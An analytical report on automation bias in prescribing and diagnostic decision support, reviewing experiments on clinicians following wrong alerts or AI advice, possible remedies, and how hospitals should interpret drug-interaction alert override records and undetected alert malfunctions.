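The experiment does not show that interruptions on a ward are harmless. Students were interrupted once per scenario with a short dose calculation, and their half-finished orders were still on the screen when they returned. A doctor called away to an emergency may come back an hour later to a different patient. Students found the longer scenarios more demanding, but they missed nearly half the dangers in the simple ones too, so an effect of complexity would have been hard to detect.

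The checker was also wrong unusually often, in half of the scenarios in which it was switched on, and this may have made some students suspicious. Prescribers might catch a smaller share of errors from a checker that is rarely wrong, although ward doctors used to irrelevant alerts might reject more of the false alerts.

### General practitioners who changed correct prescriptions

*Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) tested 26 general practitioners in Britain. Each wrote prescriptions for 20 fictional patients, saw advice from simulated software and could then change the prescription. The advice was correct for 70% of patients. The doctors had an average of 16 years' clinical experience, which makes the study closer to ordinary practice. However, the software proposed treatments and did not warn about interactions.

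The share of correct prescriptions rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. Of the 520 prescriptions, doctors changed 68 from wrong to right and 27 from right to wrong. Fifteen of the 26 doctors made at least one harmful change.

Goddard expresses the 27 harmful changes as 5.2% of all cases, or 17.3% of the 156 cases with wrong advice. Both figures understate the problem because they include cases where the doctor's first prescription was already wrong. The thesis does not report how many first answers were right among the cases with wrong advice. The software's errors occurred at random, so a reasonable guess is about half, or 79 cases. On that estimate, doctors kept a correct answer despite wrong advice about 66% of the time. By the same method, they adopted correct advice in only about 38% of the cases where their first answer was wrong.

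The doctors changed their answer about as often when it was right and the advice was wrong (34%) as when it was wrong and the advice was right (38%). They did better with the software mainly because most of its advice was correct, and they showed little sign of being able to tell good advice from bad. If the software had made more errors, they could have done worse with it than without it.

Doctors who trusted the simulator changed more prescriptions, and doctors had been less confident in the answers they changed. But of the four doctors who said afterwards that they had found the software unreliable, two had still replaced correct prescriptions with wrong ones. Similarly, in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study mostly of nurses, participants gave incorrect recommendations lower trust ratings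 but still accepted half of them. A hospital therefore can't learn whether its staff follow the checker's errors just by asking whether they trust it.

Only 26 doctors completed the study, although a mailing company invited about 3,000 and others heard about it from colleagues. Those 26 may have been unusually interested in such software. The study also found only 27 harmful changes, so it had little chance of detecting what makes such changes more likely.

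#### The pooled estimate of 26%

The same thesis combines four older experiments and finds that wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Writers on automation bias often quote this figure as the increase in commission errors, but it is a relative increase. People made a wrong decision in 54% of cases with the advice and 42% without it.

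None of the four experiments involved interaction alerts. In three, doctors read heart tracings with or without a computer's wrong interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in computer-generated or handwritten drug infusion orders, which tests whether people overlook errors more than whether they follow wrong advice. The estimate is good evidence that wrong output can mislead clinicians, but a poor guide to how many will follow a false drug alert. That number depends on how plausible the alert is and how easily they can check it.

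### Do experienced prescribers do better?

Most experiments on reliance on AI can't show whether prescribers follow wrong alerts, because they test novices. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies from many fields that measured whether people relied on AI at the right times, and 20 used novices.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the most realistic recent test. Each of 38 intensive-care doctors worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by choosing doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI recommendation for each patient and could revise their doses. The recommendations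 were unsafe for two of the six patients.

Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, or 92% if we include the cases in which they asked for a senior colleague's opinion. They also said they would stop 29% of the safe ones, so part of their success came from a general readiness to reject advice.

The doctors did much better than the students, but their task was easier. The unsafe recommendations were extreme doses, which an intensive-care doctor can recognise at once, whereas a false interaction alert usually looks like any other alert. The doctors also knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on current patients, and being asked about stopping it prompted them to consider whether it was dangerous. No doctor had to notice a danger that the AI had not flagged.

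Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the doctors, recorded where they looked. The doctors looked more at the AI's screen after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one, but no more at the patient, the monitor or the chart. They seem to have judged the advice against what they already knew, which is enough to catch a tenfold overdose but would not reveal that a patient stopped taking warfarin last year.

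Experience probably reduces automation bias without removing it. In Goddard's study, doctors with more years of practice changed fewer prescriptions after advice, although the difference in harmful changes was not statistically significant. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on reading mammograms in which the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% with correct AI suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A senior doctor who knows warfarin well may immediately dismiss a false alert about it, but rely on the checker as much as a student would when prescribing a new cancer drug.

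Seeing how patients fare may not correct a false belief. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 doctors decided whether to give an invented drug to each of 60 fictional patients, whom an AI had labelled as highly or weakly sensitive to it. The labels were meaningless because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors saw whether the patient had recovered after every decision, yet they treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct answer was 50 for both.

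These doctors had no patient records or drug reference, so they had little reason to doubt the labels at the start. But they received immediate feedback on every patient, unlike a ward doctor who follows a false alert. A doctor who withholds a safe antibiotic because of an alert never sees that the patient would have tolerated it. If the patient recovers on the alternative, the alert may even seem correct.

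## How to get clinicians to check the advice

Telling prescribers that software can be wrong does little to make them check it. In an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students heard this warning and watched a video on how to verify a drug, yet most still followed false alerts. Lyell and colleagues also cite a study of aircrews in which automation bias persisted despite prompts to verify.

A useful remedy makes clinicians reject more wrong advice without also rejecting more correct advice. Ideally, it would also help them catch interactions the checker misses, when there is no alert to question. Researchers have tried most remedies on other tasks, such as diagnosis, so good results may not carry over to interaction alerts.

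### Training

Training is supposed to teach clinicians how a tool fails, so that they know when to doubt it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had received 20 hours of instruction on language models, including how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as ordinary references. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the patients.

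Doctors given unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given advice with errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This gap understates the effect of the errors, because the second group received sound advice on three of its six cases. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 23 points. Using the advice was optional, though, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted it.

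The trial cannot establish whether the training failed, because it had no untrained group. Its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), specifies that every doctor would complete the course before taking part. Untrained doctors might have lost just as many points, or twice as many. The trial also had no group without advice, so part of the gap may come from missing the benefit of correct advice, which a doctor who sensibly ignored ChatGPT would also have missed.

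The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of instruction. To measure what training achieves, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take a course or not, then give both groups a mixture of correct and wrong advice.

A hospital's course on its interaction checker could be much narrower than a course on language models. It could cover the checker's known gaps, such as outdated medication lists, and let new prescribers experience a false alert and a missed interaction in a simulation. The video in the student experiment, by contrast, demonstrated a correct alert. Of the 120 students, 34 opened the reference in every scenario that Lyell and colleagues analysed and 11 never opened it, so training may do more good if it concentrates on people who never check.

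### Showing how sure the software is

Prescribers don't have time to check everything, so it would help them to know which advice is most doubtful. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 30 US pharmacists. The pharmacists compared a photograph of the pills in a filled bottle with a reference image, then accepted or rejected the bottle. Each checked 100 bottles with AI advice and 100 without.

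Half the pharmacists saw only whether the AI classed the pills' imprint, colour, shape and score line as a match. The other half also saw a chart of the AI's confidence, based on 50 slightly different predictions for each photograph. The chart showed a green peak when the predictions agreed and was flat and multicoloured when they didn't. The researchers deliberately chose enough difficult images to lower the AI's accuracy from 98% to 79%.

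This table gives the share of correct decisions:

| Situation | No AI | AI without uncertainty | AI with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI rejects it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI approves it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Correct drug, AI approves it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Correct drug, AI rejects it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The second row matters most for safety, because a patient could receive the wrong drug. The uncertainty chart's apparent protection against the AI's mistake could easily be due to chance. Each participant saw only two such bottles, so each group of 15 made 30 of these decisions. The percentages correspond to 25 correct decisions with the chart and 23 without it. The comparison with no AI is also uncertain because those trials used different photographs.

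The other rows contain more decisions, and they reveal a cost. When the AI correctly approved a bottle, pharmacists who saw the chart still rejected 5.9% of them, compared with 0.8% of those whose colleagues saw only the match. Combining all four rows gives these totals for every 100 bottles:

| | Wrong drugs accepted | Correct drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| AI without uncertainty | 2.3 | 3.5 |
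| AI with uncertainty | 1.2 | 5.7 |

Lester and colleagues think catching more wrong drugs justifies the extra double-checks. That argument is stronger for the experiment, where 24% of bottles contained the wrong drug, than it would be for a pharmacy. They cite a dispensing error rate of 1.5% and an average of 1,215 prescriptions a week at a US community pharmacy. If the chart raised needless rejections by five percentage points there, staff would have about 60 more bottles to recheck each week.

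The chart's effect on speed is unclear. Pharmacists who saw it decided faster than those who didn't, for example taking 5.8 seconds instead of 7.7 when the AI approved a wrong drug, but they were also about seven years younger on average. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analysed eye movements from the same experiment. The chart made pharmacists look longer at the original photographs, which is the checking it should encourage, although Tsai and colleagues warn that extra information can also increase mental effort.

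Doubts about an interaction alert are harder to resolve. The pharmacists had both photographs in front of them, but a doctor who doubts an alert about warfarin may have to search the patient's record. A rule-based checker also has no probability to display, though it could show how strong its evidence is. If the software shows a probability or the strength of its evidence only when it raises an alert, this would not help with interactions it misses.

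### Showing the sources

A language model can cite the passages behind its answer, so that a doctor can read them before accepting it. Chanda and colleagues tested this with 46 doctors in dermatology from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question alone, the doctor saw the model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own.

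Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and 37 of the 46 doctors improved. But their response to the advice depended heavily on whether they thought a passage supported it:

| | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right: adopted the correct answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, model wrong: kept the correct answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

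The bottom row suggests that citations can make wrong advice more dangerous, but it doesn't prove that they caused the errors. Every answer came with citations, so nobody knows how many doctors would have accepted the same wrong answers without them. The doctors also rated the passages after seeing the model's answer. Those who were already unsure may have been more likely both to find a passage convincing and to change their own answer.

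The questions themselves could also explain part of the pattern. A wrong answer that closely resembles the right one will often have a passage that seems to support it, and doctors would be inclined to accept it even without the passage. The bottom row is also based on only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues propose a better experiment, in which researchers pair correct and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely discuss the same subject, and show some answers with no passage.

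Trusting an answer that seemed well supported was usually sensible. The model was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the doctors who rated the passages found at least one that supported the answer, and on 65.8% of the others. A doctor can therefore use citations reasonably and still be misled by the few wrong answers that look well supported.

Less experienced prescribers may be more likely to accept wrong advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which medical students deferred more to incorrect AI advice than experienced doctors did. Xu, one of the researchers, suggests that experts test an explanation against what they know, while less experienced users may treat the explanation itself as part of the evidence.

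The doctors in the dermatology study could not fully verify the advice because their instructions ruled out textbooks and other outside sources. They had only passages the software selected, with relevant sentences highlighted and source names hidden. A doctor on a ward can consult a separate drug reference if there is time.

An interaction alert that cites an article should also display the entry in the patient's record that triggered it. The article may correctly report that trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole raises the INR in people on warfarin, but it can't show that the patient still takes warfarin.

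### Warnings about a particular answer

After several alerts, doctors can easily forget a general reminder that software makes mistakes. A warning about a specific recommendation might direct their attention to where it is needed. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors who had all received AI training. The doctors diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice, which contained deliberate errors for three of them.

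Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light with a numerical rating for the advice on that patient. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is the most direct evidence that a change in presentation can reduce the harm from wrong advice, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The doctors saw both cues together, so it is unclear whether the traffic light was responsible. It is also unclear from the overall score whether the cues led some doctors to reject correct advice.

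#### What if the warning is wrong?

According to the trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, three language models rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings to set the color of the traffic light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, green if it is 100%, and orange in between.

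One of the three models is GPT-5.1, which also supplied the original advice. That may not matter much for planted errors, which GPT-5.1 didn't make and may detect, but it is probably less likely to detect its own errors. The other two models may make some of the same errors, since developers train language models on similar text. The traffic light could therefore work less well on a ward than in the trial.

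A mistaken red light can lead a doctor to reject good advice. A mistaken green or orange light may be worse, because the doctor could take it as confirmation. The following invented example shows how accurate the light needs to be. Suppose doctors without a light reject 60 of every 100 wrong recommendations. With it, they reject 90% of those marked red, but only 30% of the rest because the missing red light reassures them:

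| Wrong recommendations marked red, out of 100 | Red ones rejected | Others rejected | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| 50 | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| 30 | 27 | 21 | 48 |

In this example, a light that detects fewer than half the errors does more harm than good. A hospital would need to test the light on errors the software makes on its own and measure how doctors behave when the light is wrong.

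The closest evidence from real interaction alerts is discouraging. Pharmacy Times' *Prescriber Response to Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in High-Risk Patients* (2013) describes the trial of 1,029 outpatient doctors mentioned earlier. Doctors who saw a patient's latest potassium result in an alert were no more likely to follow it. The researchers reviewed the records of the ten patients with the highest potassium whose doctors had continued despite the alert. Four developed dangerously high potassium, and two of those needed hospital treatment.

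The trial didn't count doctors who lowered a dose or ordered extra blood tests, so some may have responded sensibly without cancelling the order. Judging by the reviewed records, others still seem to have overlooked a real danger. Pharmacy Times recommends naming the possible outcome, using colours or icons to show urgency, and perhaps requiring a reason before a doctor goes ahead with the order for a high-risk patient. These changes could lead doctors to heed more alerts, including false ones.

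### Recording a decision before seeing the advice

People who see advice first may build their own reasoning around it. Recording an answer beforehand at least gives them something to compare with the advice. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared both sequences with 70 US doctors and a customised version of GPT-4, a model now several generations old.

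| | Doctor decides first | AI goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 82% | 85% |
| Average time per case | 688 seconds | 631 seconds |

Doctors scored 75% before they saw any AI advice, so the advice seemed to help both when they decided first and when they saw it first. The differences between the two arrangements were not statistically significant, but on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors did significantly better when they saw the advice first. Deciding first took 57 seconds longer, or 92 seconds longer once the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the procedure.

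However, the trial included no deliberately wrong advice, and the main reason to make doctors decide first is to protect against wrong advice. Other studies suggest that any protection is incomplete. The doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues all answered first, but they gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong. The general practitioners in Goddard's experiment also wrote their own prescriptions first, then replaced some correct ones.

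Making a decision before seeing advice may make people more sceptical of it without making them better at judging it. Lester and colleagues cite a study in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they made their own decision before seeing its advice, whether or not the advice was correct. Agreeing less often would prevent some errors and cause others, and if the tool is generally accurate, it could cause more than it prevents.

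A doctor's answer may also influence a language model that sees it. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor had entered them first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The model's instructions told it to disregard the doctor's answer, but the answer apparently still influenced it. Software that offers a second opinion should withhold the doctor's answer from the model until the model has given its own.

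By the time an interaction alert appears, the doctor has already chosen a drug but may not have thought about interactions. Under a stricter design, the doctor would have to say whether the new drug interacts with anything the patient takes, and only then see the checker's result. This could reduce missed interactions when the checker finds nothing, because the doctor would already have thought about the danger.

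However, the question would appear for safe orders too. At ten seconds each, answering it for 60 orders would add ten minutes to a doctor's day, and many doctors would probably start clicking "no" out of habit. It makes more sense to ask only about a few high-risk drugs, such as warfarin, and to test the question in a simulation first.

### Putting the drug reference inside the alert

Doctors may check the advice more often if checking takes less effort. An alert could display the relevant passage from a drug reference so that the doctor doesn't have to search for it.

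In the student experiment's uninterrupted scenarios, about 65% of students withheld the safe drug after a false alert, compared with about 8% without a checker. If every student had opened the drug's page and done as well as those who opened it, about 46% would still have withheld the drug. By this rough estimate, easier access to the page would prevent only about a third of the extra errors, and perhaps fewer if the students who opened it were more careful to begin with.

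A short passage might work better than a full page. Lyell and colleagues recommend showing clinicians only relevant information, when they need it and in the form they need. Russ, Zillich and Melton (2014) redesigned alerts about allergies, interactions and diseases, and tested them in a simulation with 20 prescribers from the US Veterans Affairs health system. Indiana University School of Medicine (2014) reports that prescribing errors fell significantly, although Russ considered the remaining number too high. Repeating an alert in the same ordering session did not substantially reduce errors.

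Russ and colleagues compared old and new alert designs but did not set out to compare correct and false alerts. A clearer layout probably helps doctors understand a correct warning, but it won't necessarily help them reject a false one. To help with that, the alert's text has to include facts that could contradict the warning, such as a statement that the interaction doesn't occur when the drug is applied as a skin cream.

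How long checking takes depends on how much doctors have to read. The students typically spent about a minute per scenario on the reference. The median time for a whole scenario was 2 minutes 45 seconds with three drugs and 5 minutes 25 seconds with eight. A doctor who spent a minute on each of 40 alerts a day would spend 40 minutes checking. Reading a short passage for ten seconds per alert would take under seven minutes in total, and less if the hospital removed unnecessary alerts.

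The passage should also come from a different source than the alert. If the same publisher supplies the checker and the drug reference, a mistake in its evidence may appear in both, and a doctor who reads the passage will wrongly think a second source has confirmed the warning. A drug reference contains nothing about the individual patient, so a warfarin alert should also show the date of the last recorded dose and the latest INR.

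## How to read alert and override records

After a hospital redesigns its alerts, the easiest way to check whether prescribers respond differently is to use the log its prescribing software already keeps. For each alert, the log typically includes the time, patient, prescriber, drugs, severity grade, response and any reason given for an override.

Alert logs often lack information that a reviewer needs. In the pilot trial *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, for example, the record system did not store the original order when an alert led a clinician to change it, so the researchers had no record of the errors that the alerts had corrected.

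The word "accepted" can also mislead. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a review of 60 articles, defines accepting an alert as changing or cancelling the order so that the alert no longer applies. Some systems count a click as acceptance. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of blood-pressure alerts, when doctors placed the order that the alert had pre-selected, they signed it only about a third of the time. Accepting a MedGuard suggestion usually added a diagnosis and left the drug unchanged.

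### Alert rates and override rates

Three rates summarise the records:

```
alert rate = alerts displayed / orders screened

override rate = alerts overridden / alerts displayed

inappropriate-override rate = overrides judged wrong
                              / overrides reviewed
```

The first two come straight from the log. The third is much scarcer because someone has to read patients' records and judge each override. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 systematic reviews and found override rates in ten but the appropriateness of overrides in only three.

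*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of interaction alerts and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of them (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues) attributes such differences partly to how hospitals define an override, how they display alerts and which interactions they consider important.

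The share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate varied far more, from 3.2% to over 90%. A hospital can't use a range that wide as a benchmark unless it knows where the variation comes from.

### Why reviewers reach such different verdicts

Some extreme results come from very small numbers of overrides. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, by Poly, Islam and colleagues, lists an intensive-care study in which reviewers considered none of the interaction overrides appropriate. According to the table by Villa Zapata and colleagues, that study had only 15 interaction overrides.

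The criteria for judging overrides probably matter more. Two other studies in the review by Poly and colleagues covered outpatients from 2009 to 2011, and clinicians in both overrode about 60% of interaction alerts. Reviewers judged 12% of the overrides appropriate in one study and 68.2% in the other, although reviewers within each study agreed closely, with kappas of 0.89 and 0.84. A high kappa shows that reviewers applied their shared criteria consistently, but another team may have chosen different criteria.

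Suppose a doctor overrides a warfarin alert, gives the reason "will monitor" and never orders an INR test. A reviewer who reads the stated reason will call the override appropriate unless they also check for the test.

The share of overrides that are inappropriate also depends on the mix of alerts. If a hospital shows many irrelevant alerts, most overrides will be correct and the inappropriate share will be low, even if its doctors are careless with the few alerts that matter.

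These judgements have some connection with harm. Villa Zapata and colleagues cite a study in which adverse drug events followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones.

### Severe alerts at a Belgian teaching hospital

The lowest figure, 3.2%, matches the result in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022), which covers two years of records from the University Hospitals Leuven. Prescribers there must type a reason and enter their password to override a "very severe" alert. The checker displayed 38,409 of these alerts, about nine for every 1,000 prescriptions, and prescribers overrode 88.2% of them.

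Half the alerts warned about combining two anticoagulants. The software looked for interacting drugs within seven days before or after each order, so it flagged patients who had switched from one anticoagulant to another, as many do around an operation. Prescribers usually gave "no concurrent therapy" as their reason for overriding these alerts. Another 31.8% of alerts concerned two drugs that lengthen the QT interval. The software did not use the patient's ECG, and prescribers often replied that the interval was normal, that they were monitoring it or that they had already stopped one of the drugs.

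Pharmacists then reviewed 14,320 overrides and contacted the doctor when they thought the interaction still needed attention:

| Interaction | Overrides reviewed | Pharmacist made a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Two anticoagulants | 8,159 | 88 (1.1%) |
| Two drugs that lengthen the QT interval | 3,959 | 146 (3.7%) |
| All others | 2,202 | 219 (9.9%) |
| **Total** | **14,320** | **453 (3.2%)** |

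The low total comes mainly from the anticoagulant alerts. For the remaining interactions, pharmacists stepped in after about one override in ten.

Even these percentages don't measure how many overrides were wrong when the doctor made them. A doctor might have overridden an alert and then stopped one of the drugs or ordered an ECG before the pharmacist reviewed the case. The pharmacists also read the doctor's stated reason, which could have swayed them. Doctors accepted 79.2% of the pharmacists' recommendations, which suggests that most were sound.

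The 88 anticoagulant cases were dangerous. The patients were on both drugs, although the prescribers had stated that they weren't. Doctors accepted all of the pharmacists' recommendations in these cases. The pharmacists' review service, which also covers other prescribing problems, takes up half a full-time post.

Van De Sijpe and colleagues also surveyed the hospital's doctors, though only about one in ten replied. The main reasons respondents gave for overriding alerts were that the interaction was not clinically relevant (37.6%) or no longer present (35.3%). Even so, 88.4% considered the checker at least moderately useful.

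### How frequent overrides and automation bias can coexist

Suppose two hospitals each receive 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are justified, and doctors at each override 800:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Justified alerts accepted | 100 | 20 |
| False alerts accepted | 100 | 180 |
| Justified alerts overridden | 0 | 80 |
| False alerts overridden | 800 | 720 |
| **Override rate** | **80%** | **80%** |
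| **Inappropriate-override rate** | **0%** | **10%** |
| **Accepted alerts that were false** | **50%** | **90%** |

Doctors at Hospital A and Hospital B both override 80% of alerts. Those at Hospital A accept every justified alert, while those at Hospital B accept 20% of the justified alerts and 20% of the false ones, which is no better than choosing at random.

Hospital B's inappropriate-override rate of 10% is close to the highest it could have been. If its doctors had overridden all 100 justified alerts among their 800 overrides, the rate would have been only 12.5%. A real hospital with a low rate could have the same problem, and reviewers would have to look at accepted alerts as well to find out.

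Doctors can override most alerts and still follow many wrong ones. In the example, Hospital B's doctors override four alerts in five but accept 180 false ones. Their override rate is high because most alerts are false, and it doesn't show how they decide about each one.

A doctor can accept a false alert without automation bias, for example after checking the record and deciding that another drug would do just as well. Logs rarely record whether this happened, but the Leuven survey provides indirect evidence. Of the 173 doctors, 84 had changed a prescription because of an alert in the previous three months, while only 27 recalled opening the detailed information behind one. Even if everyone who couldn't remember had opened it, about half of those 84 must have changed a prescription without doing so, though some may have checked elsewhere.

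Alert records can't show omission errors, because the checker gave no alert in those cases. On a ward, none of the dangers that students missed in the experiment by Lyell and colleagues would appear in the override log.

### Is it alert fatigue?

Researchers often treat a high override rate as proof of alert fatigue, but they have no agreed way to measure fatigue. Only one of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined gave a working definition, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ray and colleagues propose defining fatigue as a lasting fall in the share of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after ruling out other causes such as a seasonal rise in workload, but nobody has yet tested this proposal. Under their definition, doctors who have always dismissed an irrelevant alert are not showing fatigue.

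Van De Sijpe and colleagues regard their 88 anticoagulant cases as a strong sign of alert fatigue, because doctors gave the standard reason for overriding a false alert when the danger was real. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but a doctor who meant to stop the first drug and forgot would have given the same reason.

*Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* reports lower acceptance among clinicians who receive more alerts, but the studies it covers on alert frequency contradict one another. Most were also observational, and clinicians who see more alerts may have sicker patients or see more irrelevant warnings, which could explain the lower acceptance.

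The rival view is that most overrides correctly dismiss irrelevant alerts. Pharmaceutical Press cites an emergency department study in which only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically appropriate. Doctors overrode more than 90%, and the reviewers considered most of their responses appropriate. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) found that prescribers at one US centre overrode 98.9% of allergy alerts, and that the drug definitely matched the recorded allergy in only 9.7%.

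Some overrides follow the checker's advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts. The most common reasons were "will monitor as recommended" (33%) and "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27.1%). Most of these overrides were sensible responses if the doctors did what they said, but the reasons alone don't show whether they did.

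Ray and colleagues suggest comparing override rates across types of alert, which should be similar if tired clinicians dismiss everything. In the outpatient study where reviewers approved only 12% of interaction overrides, override rates ranged from 24.4% to 85.0% across alert types. Those clinicians were evidently distinguishing between alerts, even if they often underestimated interactions. A clearer explanation of the danger might help them more than a shorter list of alerts.

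The irrelevance of most alerts explains most overrides better than fatigue does. Fatigue may still do harm by leading doctors to override correct alerts, but these are so few that they hardly affect the overall override rate. To detect fatigue, a hospital would need to track how often doctors act on correct alerts and see whether that share rises after it removes false ones.

### What happens when hospitals remove or tailor alerts

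Removing alerts usually raises the acceptance rate, but the higher rate can be misleading because the number of accepted alerts may fall. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* describes a hospital study in which staff suppressed interaction alerts of intermediate severity. The number of alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461, and acceptance rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. That implies about 404 accepted alerts before the change and 174 after. If the two periods were equally long, doctors acted on fewer than half as many alerts as before. We can't tell from the acceptance rate whether the suppressed alerts were important.

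At another hospital, switching off selected alerts raised pharmacists' acceptance rate from 4.9% to 15.6%. Both results could mean that people pay more attention when they receive fewer alerts. A simpler explanation could be that attention stays the same and the hospital removes alerts that nobody would have accepted.

Tailoring has produced a larger change. Van De Sijpe and colleagues cite a hospital that gave each interaction its own screening interval and added details about the patient, after which prescribers' acceptance rose from 6.3% to 25.5%. Alerts rose from 1,087 in the eight months before the change to 2,630 in the eight months after it, so the improvement can't have come from giving doctors fewer alerts. More relevant alerts are a likely reason, but the hospital also changed the severity grades and the display, and the study can't separate their effects. Higher acceptance does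 not necessarily mean safer treatment, which a trial of tailored intensive-care alerts examined more directly.

### Alerts that stop without anyone noticing

A fall in the number of alerts can also mean that the checker has broken. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes a reminder at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston to test the thyroid of anyone who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for a year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule.

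Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code, so their reminders continued. New patients had the new code, but they weren't due a reminder for a year. The number of reminders stayed normal for the first year, then fell gradually as existing patients stopped the drug and new ones replaced them. A researcher discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, when the reminder failed to appear during a demonstration. By then, it had appeared 23,519 times instead of an expected 33,293.

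This was a reminder about a blood test, but a new code for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole could silence the warfarin alert in the same way.

Users are much quicker to report too many alerts than too few. After a software upgrade at the same hospital, a healthy two-month-old boy's record displayed reminders for a mammogram and a cholesterol test, and staff complained immediately. When someone accidentally added conditions about sex and smoking to a rule for testing two-year-olds for lead, the alert stopped, and the fault lasted 850 days.

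Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 physicians in charge of hospital information systems, and 27 had experienced at least one malfunction. Eighteen blamed a software upgrade, and the same number blamed a change to codes or data fields. None was totally confident of catching every fault before it reached users. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so the survey can't show how common malfunctions are. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) later found similar patterns across different organisations and record systems.

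Some rules have never worked for a particular drug combination. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes a hospital whose duplicate-therapy alerts did not fire for drugs given by different routes. This makes sense for an antifungal shampoo and tablet, but the checker also gave no warning when a patient received both an oral and an injected anticoagulant. Leuven's checker, by contrast, displayed thousands of false alerts about that combination.

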